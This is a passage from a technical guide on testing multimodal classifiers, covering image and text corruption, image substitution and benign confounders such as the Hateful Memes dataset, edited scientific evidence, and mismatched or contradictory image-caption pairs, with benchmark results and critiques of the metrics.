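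Detecting a small rise in human error takes many judgements. If people mislabel 5% of undamaged posts, detecting a rise to 10% with 80% probability requires about 430 posts per corruption level, with different posts at each level. Detecting a rise to 7% requires about 2,200. Matching the modalities at a strength where people clearly begin to struggle is therefore more practical.

The tester can also match severity by how common each strength is in real traffic. If one picture in ten is blurrier than a certain level, and one text in ten has more than 4% of its characters wrong, those two strengths are equally rare. When the frequencies of all the levels are known, the expected loss from one kind of damage is

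$$\bar\Delta = \sum_s p_s \Delta_s$$

where $p_s$ is the share of posts damaged at level $s$ and $\Delta_s$ is the loss of accuracy at that level. The figures in this example are invented.

| Level | Posts with this much blur | Points lost | Posts with this many typing errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 6 | 10% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 16 | 3% | 10 |
| Average of the levels | | 8 | | 5 |
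| Expected loss in use | | 0.4 | | 1.0 |

Typing errors lower the service's accuracy by more than twice as much as blur does because they are more common, although blur looks worse if the three levels count equally.

Matching by human error shows where the classifier is weak compared with people, while matching by frequency shows which kind of damage causes more mistakes in use. Zoom blur may well be a serious weakness by the first method but hardly matter by the second, because few flood photos are taken while moving quickly towards the scene.

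### Current vision-language models

In *VLM-RobustBench*, the largest recent test of image damage, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 changes to the images in multiple-choice questions and left the text alone. Forty-two of the changes have three severity levels and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. They tested 11 open VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, and the main results are averages over nine of them. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more expert knowledge and reasoning.

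On MMBench, 64–90% of the low-severity image changes, depending on the model, lowered the score by at most one percentage point. A few changes did much more harm, the worst being upsampling, which resamples the picture, and elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of it. Individual models lost up to 34 points in their worst setting.

Zoom blur is still among the most damaging changes. At high severity on MMBench, only upsampling and elastic distortion did more harm. Zoom blur became more prominent on MMMU-Pro.

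Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, was one of the mildest changes in the older benchmark. Here, its low setting lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Glass blur also did more harm at low severity than at medium or high. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that visible severity predicts difficulty poorly. But they chose their own severity settings, so the result could also mean that their low setting disturbs fine detail more than its name suggests. Either way, a result for "glass blur, low" in one benchmark doesn't carry over to another.

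Some of the other reversals between severity levels may be due to chance. The questions are a sample, 869 from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, so the results have sampling variance. Saxena and colleagues argue that fixed random seeds rule this out, but the seeds fix only the damage. If the damage changes whether a model is right on 10% of questions, the 95% interval for a single drop in accuracy is about ±2.1 points on MMBench and ±2.7 on MMMU-Pro. Differences of a point or two between levels are therefore weak evidence of a real reversal.

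The on-or-off changes can also alter the correct answer. Turning the picture upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inversion turns a white car black. If a question asks about position or colour, the model's new answer may be correct for the changed picture, so part of these losses may not be errors.

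To allow for models that hardly use the image, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss by the benefit of having the picture at all:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. At 100%, the damaged picture is no better than none, and above 100% the model would do better without it. Upsampling at high severity reached 65.6% on MMBench, so it destroyed about two thirds of the picture's value.

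Like the ratio of flip rates under blurring and shuffling, this measure becomes unstable when the images contribute little. Removing the images lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro by only 7.1 points, and the worst damage lowered it by 7.4. Saxena and colleagues call damage above 100% "truly adversarial", but the 0.3-point difference here amounts to about two questions.

Robustness did not increase with model size. Accuracy fell by more than a tenth in 3.8% of settings for both the 4-billion and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, and in 9.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. Model families also had different weaknesses. Strong shot noise, the grain that comes from low light, lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Gemma and about 5 for the Qwen models.

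Character errors seem to do less harm to recent models, at least in classification. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested text-only models on XNLI, a multilingual version of the entailment task. Qwen's accuracy barely changed at 10% noise, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points at the highest noise level. Accuracy fell more in mathematical reasoning, where Qwen dropped from about 40% to 27% at 70% noise. In *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025), five kinds of character noise lowered a medical VLM's accuracy on closed questions by 1.84–5.35%.

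Qwen's loss on XNLI and the medical VLM's losses are smaller than TCL's 16.4% relative drop from character errors, but the tasks and noise levels differ. No published test seems to have corrupted both the text and the image inputs of current VLMs at matched severity, so it is unclear which modality is now more vulnerable to noise.

The length of the text probably also matters. Hendriksen and colleagues tested two retrieval datasets with both their standard captions and more detailed ones written by another team. Their text changes reduced performance less with the detailed captions. In a longer caption, the intact words can make up for the damaged ones. The flood post has only ten words, so each typing error affects a large share of it.

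### Sound and video

Inputs to audio-visual classifiers suffer similar damage. A security camera, for example, may record wind noise or lose part of the signal. *RobustA* (2025) tests detectors of unusual events against visual corruptions that include bit errors, rain and motion blur, and audio corruptions that include bit errors, reverberation and random dropouts.

*AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) corrupted sound and picture together, for example by adding raindrops to the video and the sound of heavy rain to the audio. On clips with 309 possible labels, the accuracy of CAV-MAE, a classifier trained on the task, fell from 65.5% to 35.5% at the highest of five severities. These tests can't show how much of the loss came from each modality.

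Which model looks more robust depends on the measure. The accuracy of ImageBind, a general model that had not been trained on these labels, fell from 28.2% to 10.3%. It lost fewer points than CAV-MAE, so its "absolute robustness" (one minus the points lost divided by 100) is higher, at 0.82 against 0.70. But it lost a larger share of its accuracy, so its "relative robustness" (one minus the relative drop) is lower, at 0.36 against 0.54. A model with very low accuracy to begin with always has high absolute robustness, because it has few points to lose.

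### Running a noise test

The tester should start with how real posts reach the classifier, because each step suggests a kind of damage to test. A photograph might be taken on a phone, compressed by a messaging app, resized by a platform, and resized again by the classifier. Text might be typed in a hurry or extracted from a screenshot by OCR. Resizing deserves particular attention, because resampling did so much harm in *VLM-RobustBench* and two software libraries can resize the same picture slightly differently.

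The damage should also be added at the right point in this path, because grain added to a large photograph partly averages out when the classifier shrinks the image, while the same grain added after shrinking stays at full strength.

Next, the tester applies one kind of damage at a time over a range of strengths and keeps the other modality clean, as *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) does for both images and text. The range should include zero, because an undamaged post that goes through the same program should get the same prediction as before. This check would catch a fault like the one suspected in ALBEF's results. For typing errors, repeating the test with several random seeds helps, because a typo in "No" matters more than one in "since".

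A plot of accuracy against corruption strength is more informative than an average. Suppose one classifier loses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points at five increasing levels of corruption, and another loses 0, 0, 1, 4 and 25. Both lose 6 points on average. If corruption in real posts never exceeds level 3, the second classifier is clearly better, but if level 5 occurs often, it may be unusable.

It also helps to draw a horizontal line showing accuracy without the damaged modality. Where the curve falls below this line, the classifier is less accurate with the damaged input than without it, and a rule that discards very blurred pictures might improve the service.

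The test posts should be an ordinary sample. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) favours questions whose answers change as the corruption gets more severe. This selection helps show how models fail, but it overstates how often they fail on ordinary inputs.

Finally, people should label a sample at every severity level, and their accuracy should be plotted alongside the classifier's, because the strongest settings can destroy the evidence for the label. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) describes one kind of damage at level 5 as making edges and boundaries disappear. Centre crops, which *BRUCE* (2026) includes among its image changes, can remove the relevant object. Once people can no longer find the label, the original label is no longer a fair standard, and the classifier should abstain or ask for a better picture.

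## Substituting the image

In an image substitution test, the tester replaces or edits the picture and leaves the text unchanged. A substitute picture is undamaged, unlike a blurred or compressed original, but it may show something different.

The test has two versions. In the first, the new picture suits the text as well as the old one did, so the label should stay the same. For example, a photograph of the broken bridge taken from the other bank still shows damage to infrastructure. In the second, the new picture changes what the post means, so the label should change. If the flood text appears with a photograph of a family waiting on a roof, the right label is "affected individuals". The tester should report the two results separately, because averaging them would hide that a classifier ignores pictures.

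Some substitute images fit neither version. For example, a photograph of the bridge before the flood contradicts the text, and none of the five headings is clearly right. Such pairs belong with the mismatched and contradictory pairs.

### Benign confounders

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 10,000 memes, built at Facebook AI, that contains the best-known label-changing substitutes. The researchers used both versions of image substitution.

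The researchers first made label-preserving substitutions because they needed pictures they could legally share. They filtered over a million social media images down to about 46,000 candidate memes. For each one, annotators searched the Getty Images stock library for a picture that would keep the meme's meaning and intent. If they found one, they rebuilt the meme with the new picture and the old text; otherwise they discarded it. Other annotators then rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The ratings cover only the rebuilt memes, so they don't show how often the new picture changed the label.

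For the hateful memes, annotators next looked for benign confounders, which are minimal replacements of the image or the text that make a hateful meme harmless. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with a meme that is mean but not hate speech.

| | Picture of a skunk | Picture of roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | Mean | Harmless (image confounder) |
| "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless (text confounder) | |

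A text-only classifier gives both memes in the top row the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. An image-only classifier has the same problem with the two skunk memes. Both kinds of confounder are necessary, because without the text confounder an image-only classifier could succeed by labeling skunk images mean and rose images harmless.

However, classifying confounders correctly doesn't prove that a classifier relates the picture to the text. In this example, it could add 0.4 for the first text and 0.4 for the skunk, and call a meme mean when the total exceeds 0.6. That rule gets all three memes right without any cross-modal interaction. Such a rule would be hard to apply successfully to thousands of memes, since the skunk would count as evidence of meanness beside every other text. But only a test like EMAP can rule out that the classifier works this way.

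The term "image confounder" can cause confusion because papers define it differently. Kiela and colleagues use it for an example with a new image, while Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, use it for a pair with the same image and different texts.

### Scoring the pairs

Suppose a test has 100 hateful memes and, for each one, an image confounder with the same text. The table compares three classifiers.

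| Classifier | Right on originals | Right on substitutes | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the original texts perfectly, ignores pictures | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| Notices 60 of the 100 new pictures | 100 | 60 | 80% | 60% |

Pair accuracy distinguishes the first two classifiers, even though accuracy doesn't. A pair accuracy well below 25% suggests that the classifier usually gives both versions the same answer.

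Overall accuracy on the Hateful Memes test set is harder to interpret because the set mixes several kinds of memes. Of its 1,000 memes, 400 are hateful only through the combination of text and image, 100 are hateful through one modality alone, 200 are image confounders, 200 are text confounders and 100 are other harmless memes. In principle, a text-only classifier could reach 80% accuracy by getting only the image confounders wrong.

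| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.7% | |
| Image features only | 52.4% | 57.7 |
| BERT, text only | 62.8% | 69.0 |
| BERT and an image network, vectors joined | 61.5% | 67.8 |
| Visual BERT, pre-trained on captioned images | 69.5% | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o with a definition of hate in the prompt | 75.5% | 74.2 |

AUROC, given here in percent, is the probability that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random harmless one. The first five rows are from 2020. Joining the vectors, the design that Verma and colleagues later tested with dilution, did no better than text alone.

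The GPT-4o result comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*. The model's accuracy is about nine points below that of humans, and its AUROC is no higher than Visual BERT's in 2020. The accuracy is also below the 80% that a text-only classifier could reach in principle, so the score alone doesn't show how much GPT-4o used the pictures. Newer models may well do better, but the memes have been public for years and could be in their training data.

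On the 2,000 memes of the later competition test set, GPT-4o reached 76.9% accuracy, about the same as the most accurate of the 2020 winners (76.5%), which had been trained on the dataset. Lippe and colleagues count only 729 hateful memes in that test set, so always answering "not hateful" would score 64%.

### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

Lippe and colleagues found that their classifier, built on the image-and-text model UNITER, did well when the text of a hateful meme changed but struggled when the image changed. To address this, they sampled memes three times as often during training if their text also appeared in a meme with a different label. With this change, AUROC on the development set fell from 79.8 to 79.6. It rose to 80.0 only when they also gave hateful memes more weight, so there is little evidence that the extra sampling helped by itself.

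*Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the two kinds of confounder, using 100 hateful memes that show well-known people. The researchers made the image confounders by manually replacing the person, for example exchanging Anne Frank and Adolf Hitler, and the text confounders with Polyjuice, a program that writes altered versions of a sentence. They tested one design, which joins text and image vectors, after training it on three meme datasets. They also trained versions with a machine-written description of each picture added to the meme's text. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

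| Training data | Picture replaced | Text replaced |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and US election memes | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| The same, with descriptions | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Misogynous memes | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| The same, with descriptions | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| The same, with descriptions | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Repeating the test with descriptions and the people's names added to the test memes gave six more comparisons. Across all 12, the gap averaged 0.18 in favour of the text confounders. Eleven comparisons favoured the text confounders, and one went the other way by 0.02. For the models trained on COVID-19 and election memes, the gap averaged only about 0.06.

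Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the predicted label stays the same when the picture changes. F1 is indirect evidence for this, and a flip rate would have been better. On balanced pairs, a classifier whose prediction never changes with the picture gets a macro-F1 between 0.33 and 0.50. Two of the models score within that range, at 0.42 and 0.43, but the scores of 0.17 and 0.10 are far below it. Either the test sets weren't balanced, or the new pictures did change the predictions behind those low scores, often to the wrong label.

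The image changes may also be harder to detect than the text changes. Detecting the new picture requires recognising a face, which the image network probably couldn't do, while a changed sentence may contain obviously different words. Supplying the names and descriptions raised the scores on image confounders by only 0.03 on average, so face recognition is probably not the whole explanation. The sample is also small. With 100 memes, a simple percentage has a margin of about ±10 points, and all 12 comparisons reuse the same memes.

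Aggarwal and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much the text contributed to each prediction. They masked random subsets of words and image patches, measured how the output changed when each word or patch was present, and added up the contributions of each modality. The text's average share was 83%. As printed, the formula adds positive and negative contributions, which can cancel, so the percentage is only rough. Training with descriptions lowered the text's share to 52%, but every model then did worse on the image confounders, so a larger contribution from the image didn't mean the classifier used it correctly.

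### Altering the evidence for a claim

A label-changing test can also edit the picture instead of replacing it. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the dataset that Wu and colleagues later used in their rewriting test. Earlier datasets created false claims by editing true ones, often by adding "not", so a model could learn to label negative sentences false without using the evidence. Ho and colleagues kept each claim and changed its figure or table. Since the same sentence appears once with each label, a model can't infer the label from its wording alone.

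Eleven annotators first checked that the original evidence supported the claim. In tables, they then changed cell values, swapped row or column names, or added and removed rows and columns. In figures, they flipped a graph, swapped legend entries or category labels, or brought in a graph from elsewhere in the paper. These edits produced refuted examples from 788 of the 876 supported ones. For the other 88 claims, 67 of them about figures, the annotators found no edit that was both logical and challenging.

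| Model | Macro-F1 on the test set | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 68.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 71.4% | 46.3% |
| o4-mini | 79.1% | 60.6% |

LLaVA nearly always gave the same verdict on both versions, so its answers hardly depended on the edited detail. Its pair accuracy was far below the 25% that guessing would give, although its F1 was about what guessing would give. The models also did worse with figures than with tables. For o4-mini, pair accuracy was 53.3% with figures and 65.6% with tables.

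Ho and colleagues call the claims without a usable edit a hard subset because models had such low macro-F1 scores on them, such as 43.1% for o4-mini on 33 figure claims. But macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for both labels, and all these claims are supported, so any mistake puts the score below 50%. A score of 43.1% corresponds to 25 right answers out of 33, or 76%, which is not unusually low.

A later competition on this dataset revealed a flaw in how the pairs were presented. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best two of 14 teams reached a pair accuracy of 98.1%. All six top-ranked systems used the fact that each claim came with two versions of its evidence, typically by comparing the versions and giving them opposite labels. The best system that judged each version separately reached 73.8%. In one team's own tests on the development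 set, without pair information, Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2%.

These scores may not be far from what people can do. In a check of 80 examples, people had a macro-F1 of 88–90%. If their errors on the two versions of a claim were independent, their pair accuracy would be roughly 77–81%.

A tester should therefore run the two members of a pair in separate calls, with no shared history. *SciLens* (2026), a system for the same task, deliberately leaves the paired version out of the model's input. If the pairs are also used for training, both members should go into the same split, as Lippe and colleagues arranged for the memes in their development set. Otherwise, the classifier may be tested on one member after learning the label of the other.

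### Retrieving a substitute

Before choosing a substitute, the tester should write down which details of the original image determine its label. For the flood post, these are the fallen span and the water. A substitute meant to preserve the label must keep these details, but can vary the angle, light and background. If the substitute is meant to change the label, it must replace those details with ones that support a specified new label.

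Retrieval is a good way to find substitute images for large tests. The tester describes the wanted picture in a sentence, ranks an image collection by similarity to that sentence, removes near-copies of the original and pictures from the training data, and has people choose among the top results. Ranking works best with a different encoder from the classifier's own. If both use CLIP, the classifier's encoder will also represent a picture that ranks as similar as being similar, which makes a label-preserving test too easy.

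UnHateMeme, the system in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, automates image substitution to make hateful memes harmless. GPT-4o describes a suitable new picture, CLIP finds the four closest matches in a collection of harmless images, and GPT-4o picks one. For memes whose hate came from combining text and picture, the system made 282 altered versions, half with a new picture and half with a new text. By majority vote, human judges found 17.7% still hateful and 18.8% incoherent. Anyone using these versions as benign confounders would need to relabel the hateful ones first.

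### Choosing a substitute by hand

People can find substitute images that depend on irony or cultural knowledge, which a similarity search will often miss. The person who chooses the image shouldn't also label the new pair.

Choosing substitute images by hand takes time. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each final meme in the Hateful Memes dataset, including filtering and rating. At that rate, 100 originals and 100 substitutes would take 90 hours. The person choosing may also have habits, such as always using bright, cheerful pictures for harmless memes, and a classifier could learn those habits if the substitutes appear in its training data.

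### Generating a substitute

An image editor can keep most of the original picture, so a changed prediction is easier to trace to one detail. The editing instruction should name what is in the picture now, what should replace it and what must stay.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives useful criteria for image edits, although it uses the edited images for training, not testing. Given a picture and a four-option question, a VLM picks one wrong option that a single local edit could make true. The edit may change only one object or attribute, and must make the new answer clearly true and the old one clearly false. The VLM must reject options that need tiny details or a new camera angle. The editor completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, at about 0.15 yuan per finished image.

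A completed edit can still be wrong, so the next step is to check where the picture changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the target object automatically, then requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. If the edit adds an object, the outline has to come from the edited picture, since the object isn't in the original.

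*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one small object from each picture. It rejects an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the intended object. Of the candidates, 35.5% of 8,000 from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another passed all the filters. In a manual check of 141 random examples, 87.9% had both a correct edit and a correct description of it.

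Strict filters limit the test to pictures that are easy to edit. In the second dataset, the 2,466 accepted examples come from only 561 photographs, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling photographs rather than individual examples.

### Checking for traces of the edit

Even an edit that looks perfect can leave traces, because many generative editors redraw the whole picture and slightly change its texture. A classifier might respond to those traces instead of to the new content.

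This matters most for misinformation. *Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic detector found manipulated pictures in about 66.4% of fake articles and 10.0% of real ones in a Twitter dataset. If fake and real articles were equally common, 87% of the articles with manipulated pictures would be fake. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat signs of editing as evidence of falsehood, and it would then label a true post fake after a harmless edit. This may explain part of the large losses that Li and colleagues found when they replaced real news photographs with generated variants.

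The basic control is to send the original image through the same editor with an instruction to keep everything as it is, then run the classifier on the result. In *Counterfactual Tests*, which includes this control, removing an object shifted the models' answers more than reconstruction alone did. If a content edit changes 30% of a classifier's predictions and the control edit changes 12%, the 12% estimates the effect of the editing process alone. Subtracting it from the 30% gives only a rough estimate of the effect of the content, since the two edits may change predictions on different posts.

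A second control makes a real change to something irrelevant, such as removing a parked bicycle from the picture of the broken bridge. It shows whether the classifier reacts to any visible change, even an irrelevant one. Whether an object is irrelevant depends on the task. The bicycle could matter if someone had to abandon it in the flood.

When an edit changes the label, it is better to run both images in the pair through the editor, so that editing traces appear equally often with each label. The tester can then train a small image-only classifier to distinguish the altered images from the reconstructed ones, using examples in which the altered content varies. If the classifier succeeds on new content, the two groups probably still differ in some editing trace.

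Finally, the new pairs need blind relabelling, because confirming that the skunk is gone doesn't show that the meme is harmless. In *Counterfactual Tests*, three annotators also judged 60 of the edited pairs. They found that the right object had been removed in 93.3% of their judgements, but that the task was still coherent and answerable in only 86.1%.

### Recent models on edited pictures

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) used generated edits to test the explanations of five VLMs on 120 questions, and found that the choice of image editor affected the scores only slightly. *Counterfactual Tests* used the object-removal pairs to test the explanations of eight open models. These explanations sometimes omitted the removed object even when its removal had changed the answer probabilities considerably. Comparing a model's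 predictions on both pictures is therefore a better way to measure an object's influence than relying on the model's explanation.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy on pictures that contradict what a model has probably learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. They also put the ordinary pictures through the image generator, and kept a picture only if two annotators who didn't know the intended label both chose that label. On the combined set of ordinary and altered pictures, five models of about 30 billion parameters scored between 44.1% (Qwen3.5-27B) and 75.2% (Gemma-4-31B).

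Giving the models 16 solved examples beforehand raised these scores by 9.7 to 30.3 points. For the largest model tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The model could evidently detect the new detail in many of the pictures it had got wrong, but its learned expectations had probably overridden that detail.

The solved examples may also have biased the models toward unusual answers. In the leg-counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. A tester who adds solved examples to the prompt should therefore report results for both kinds of picture. If the deployed classifier won't have such examples, the score without them should remain the main result.

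## Mismatched and contradictory pairs

An image and a text can each be intact but not belong together. If a program skips one row while joining a table of posts to a folder of pictures, every later post gets the picture for a neighbouring post. Captions collected from the web may be file names or advertisements. People also attach old photographs to new events. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a railway bridge that collapsed in Russia in June 2020, which a later post presented as damage from the war in Ukraine in 2022.

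Audio can also fail to match the video or text that accompanies it. An editor may attach the audio from another clip, or the right audio half a second late. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, describes voice assistant users who correct a mistake aloud while the written conversation history keeps the old version.

### Random, hard and contradictory pairs

A random mismatch pairs the text of one post with the picture from another post chosen at random, such as a text about a flood with a photo of a birthday cake. These pairs are easy to make and usually easy to detect. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) gave CLIP news captions, each with its true photograph and four random ones. Without any training on news, CLIP picked the true photograph 97.4% of the time.

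For a hard mismatch, the tester chooses a wrong picture that resembles the right one, such as a broken bridge in another country. Indexing errors often produce hard mismatches too. For example, if the posts are sorted by time, a post mistakenly paired with the next row's picture may get another picture of the same flood.

In a contradictory pair, the text and picture give incompatible information about the same thing. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In an object conflict, the text implies the presence of an object that isn't in the picture, as when someone asks about the colour of a ball but the picture shows only a surfing dog. In an attribute conflict, the text might describe an apple as red when the picture shows a green one. In a relationship conflict, the text might place a cat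 on a table when the picture shows it on the floor.

They write the object conflict as

$$\text{Obj}(\mathcal{T}) \not\subseteq \text{Obj}(\mathcal{V})$$

which means that the text $\mathcal{T}$ mentions at least one object that is absent from the picture $\mathcal{V}$. This works for questions about a picture but is too strict for posts. The flood text says "We are fine", and the photograph of the bridge needn't show any people. Luo and colleagues likewise note that genuine news captions often mention people who aren't in the picture. For posts, a missing object is a contradiction only if the text claims or implies that the picture shows it.

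### Three correct responses

A test can require the classifier to report the mismatch, follow the modality the task names, or abstain. For example, a post might say "The bridge came down last night" under a photograph of cars crossing that bridge, apparently taken this morning. The table shows how four outputs would score under each rule.

| Output | Report the mismatch | Follow the text | Follow the picture | Abstain |
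|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Damage to infrastructure" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Not humanitarian" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Image and text do not match" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| No label, sent to a person | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The right rule for a mismatched pair depends on how the output is used. A misinformation team needs to know that the picture and text disagree, so the classifier should report the mismatch. A radiology tool may be required to prioritise the scan over the patient's notes, so its label should follow the scan. The relief organisation mainly needs to avoid acting on a wrong label, so it is enough for the classifier to abstain and send the post to a person.

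A tester who doesn't choose a rule can still measure which modality a model prefers, but can't call either answer an error.

### Out-of-context news photographs

Luo and colleagues built their dataset from the captions and photographs of four news organisations. They paired each caption with its true photograph and with a misleading one chosen by one of four rules: it resembles the caption, its own caption resembles the original caption, it shows the same person in another context, or it shows the same kind of scene at another event. The two photographs had to be at least 30 days apart. Except under the same-person rule, their captions could not share any names, which reduces the risk that the misleading photograph is actually a correct match.

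CLIP was also used to filter out easy cases. In the final dataset, CLIP without further training scores the true photograph higher than the false one exactly half the time.

CLIP-based classifiers were trained to tell the true pairs from the mismatched ones. Half the pairs in each test are mismatched, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Test pairs | True pairs accepted | Mismatches detected | Accuracy |
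|---|---|---|---|
| Picture resembles the caption | 75.4% | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| Captions resemble each other | 74.1% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Same person | 61.8% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Same kind of scene | 78.4% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Equal mix of the four | 70.1% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| Equal mix, after training on all the data | 75.7% | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| People, on 200 pairs from the mix | 96.2% | 35.0% | 65.6% |

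Luo and colleagues conclude that the best of these classifiers matches human performance on the 200 pairs. Its overall accuracy is about the same as people's, but its errors are very different. If 100 of 10,000 posts were mismatched, then at the rates in the last two rows the classifier would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag about 2,400 matched posts, while people would catch 35 and wrongly flag about 380.

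The workers were also asked a question that was easier to say yes to, which was whether the image *could* belong to the caption. Luo and colleagues told them not to search the web. A photograph of a politician at another summit could belong, so "yes" is a sensible answer even when the dataset counts it as wrong. All five workers said yes to 31 of the 100 mismatched pairs. Luo and colleagues estimate that two thirds of these could be recognized as mismatched with more knowledge, such as who is in the picture. The other ten or so may contain no usable clue.

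These scores are from 2021, and newer models probably do better. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) calls the dataset the largest benchmark for the task and tests on the 7,264 test pairs in the equal mix. It also uses evidence that other researchers added to the dataset in 2022, including captions found by searching the web for the image.

Outside evidence of this kind is often necessary. If someone posts a photograph of last year's flood with a text about this year's, the two may not contradict each other. Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh (2026), in *D-SECURE*, point out that a detector that sees only the post can't tell whether an unedited image supports a false story. Their system therefore searches the web first and then looks for signs of editing in posts that the search didn't refute.

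A tester should report results with and without evidence from search, because a classifier that fails without it may simply lack the information. The tester should also check the search results. For a true pair, they can include the original article with the same caption, and the classifier can then succeed just by matching identical texts.

### When one modality gives the answer away

A classifier can score well on mismatch detection without using the picture. TamperedNews, an earlier dataset, creates mismatches by swapping names in news articles, and the task is to choose which of two articles belongs to a picture. Luo and colleagues gave BERT only the names from the articles. It scored 90% when the swapped names were of people and 96% when they were of outdoor places, while the original system, which uses the pictures, scored 93% and 76%. Swapping had left odd combinations of names that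 a text model could recognise.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found similar shortcuts in two popular misinformation tests. On VMU-Twitter, an image-only classifier scored 81.0%, while the same design with both inputs scored 77.3%. The dataset was made for finding manipulated images, and its 16,440 training tweets share only 410 images, so the text added little useful information. On COSMOS, a set of news and fact-checked claims, the best text-only classifier scored 72.6%, while its two multimodal versions scored 66.9% and 61.8%. In a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, 41% were false claims with largely decorative images.

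VERITE is designed to remove these shortcuts. It has 1,000 pairs based on articles by the fact-checkers Snopes and Reuters: 338 true pairs, 338 true images with a false caption, and 324 true captions with an image from another context. Each true image and nearly every true caption appears twice, once in a true pair and once in a misleading one. Papadopoulos and colleagues also removed words like "supposedly" from the false captions and reworded them to match the style of the true ones.

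This balancing helps, but a single-modality classifier can still beat chance on VERITE, so single-modality baselines are still necessary. The false captions appear only in the false-caption class, and the out-of-context images only in the out-of-context class. A text-only classifier that recognised every false caption and labelled everything else true would score 67.6% on the three-way task, and the equivalent image-only classifier would score 66.2%, compared with 33.8% for labelling every pair true. In NewsCLIPpings, every caption appears once with each label, so a text-only classifier can't beat 50%. An image-only version of CLIP scored 52.9% on the equal mix.

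### Captions that contradict the picture

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested models on captions that contradict a picture about one object or colour. They paired labelled pictures from five datasets with captions that used a random wrong label, such as "A photo of a cat" for a picture of a dog, and asked the models either what the picture shows or what the caption says. For comparison, they also gave each model only the picture or only the caption, whichever the question was about.

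The four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, nearly always did worse when the input they weren't asked to report contradicted the right answer. Most of their wrong answers were that input's label. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble reporting the caption than the picture, but LLaVA-1.5 had trouble reporting the picture on two of the datasets. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on most of the data but did poorly on pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

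Hua and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. On one dataset, the probes could recover both labels, and in the last layers they predicted with close to 100% accuracy whether the picture and caption agreed. So a model can encode a mismatch and still give the wrong answer. It is less clear whether such a probe would work as a practical detector, because random labels make obvious mismatches.

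In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report results for newer models on MC², a set of 2,000 pictures paired with longer texts that contradict them. They also rewrote each text to agree with its picture, as a matched control.

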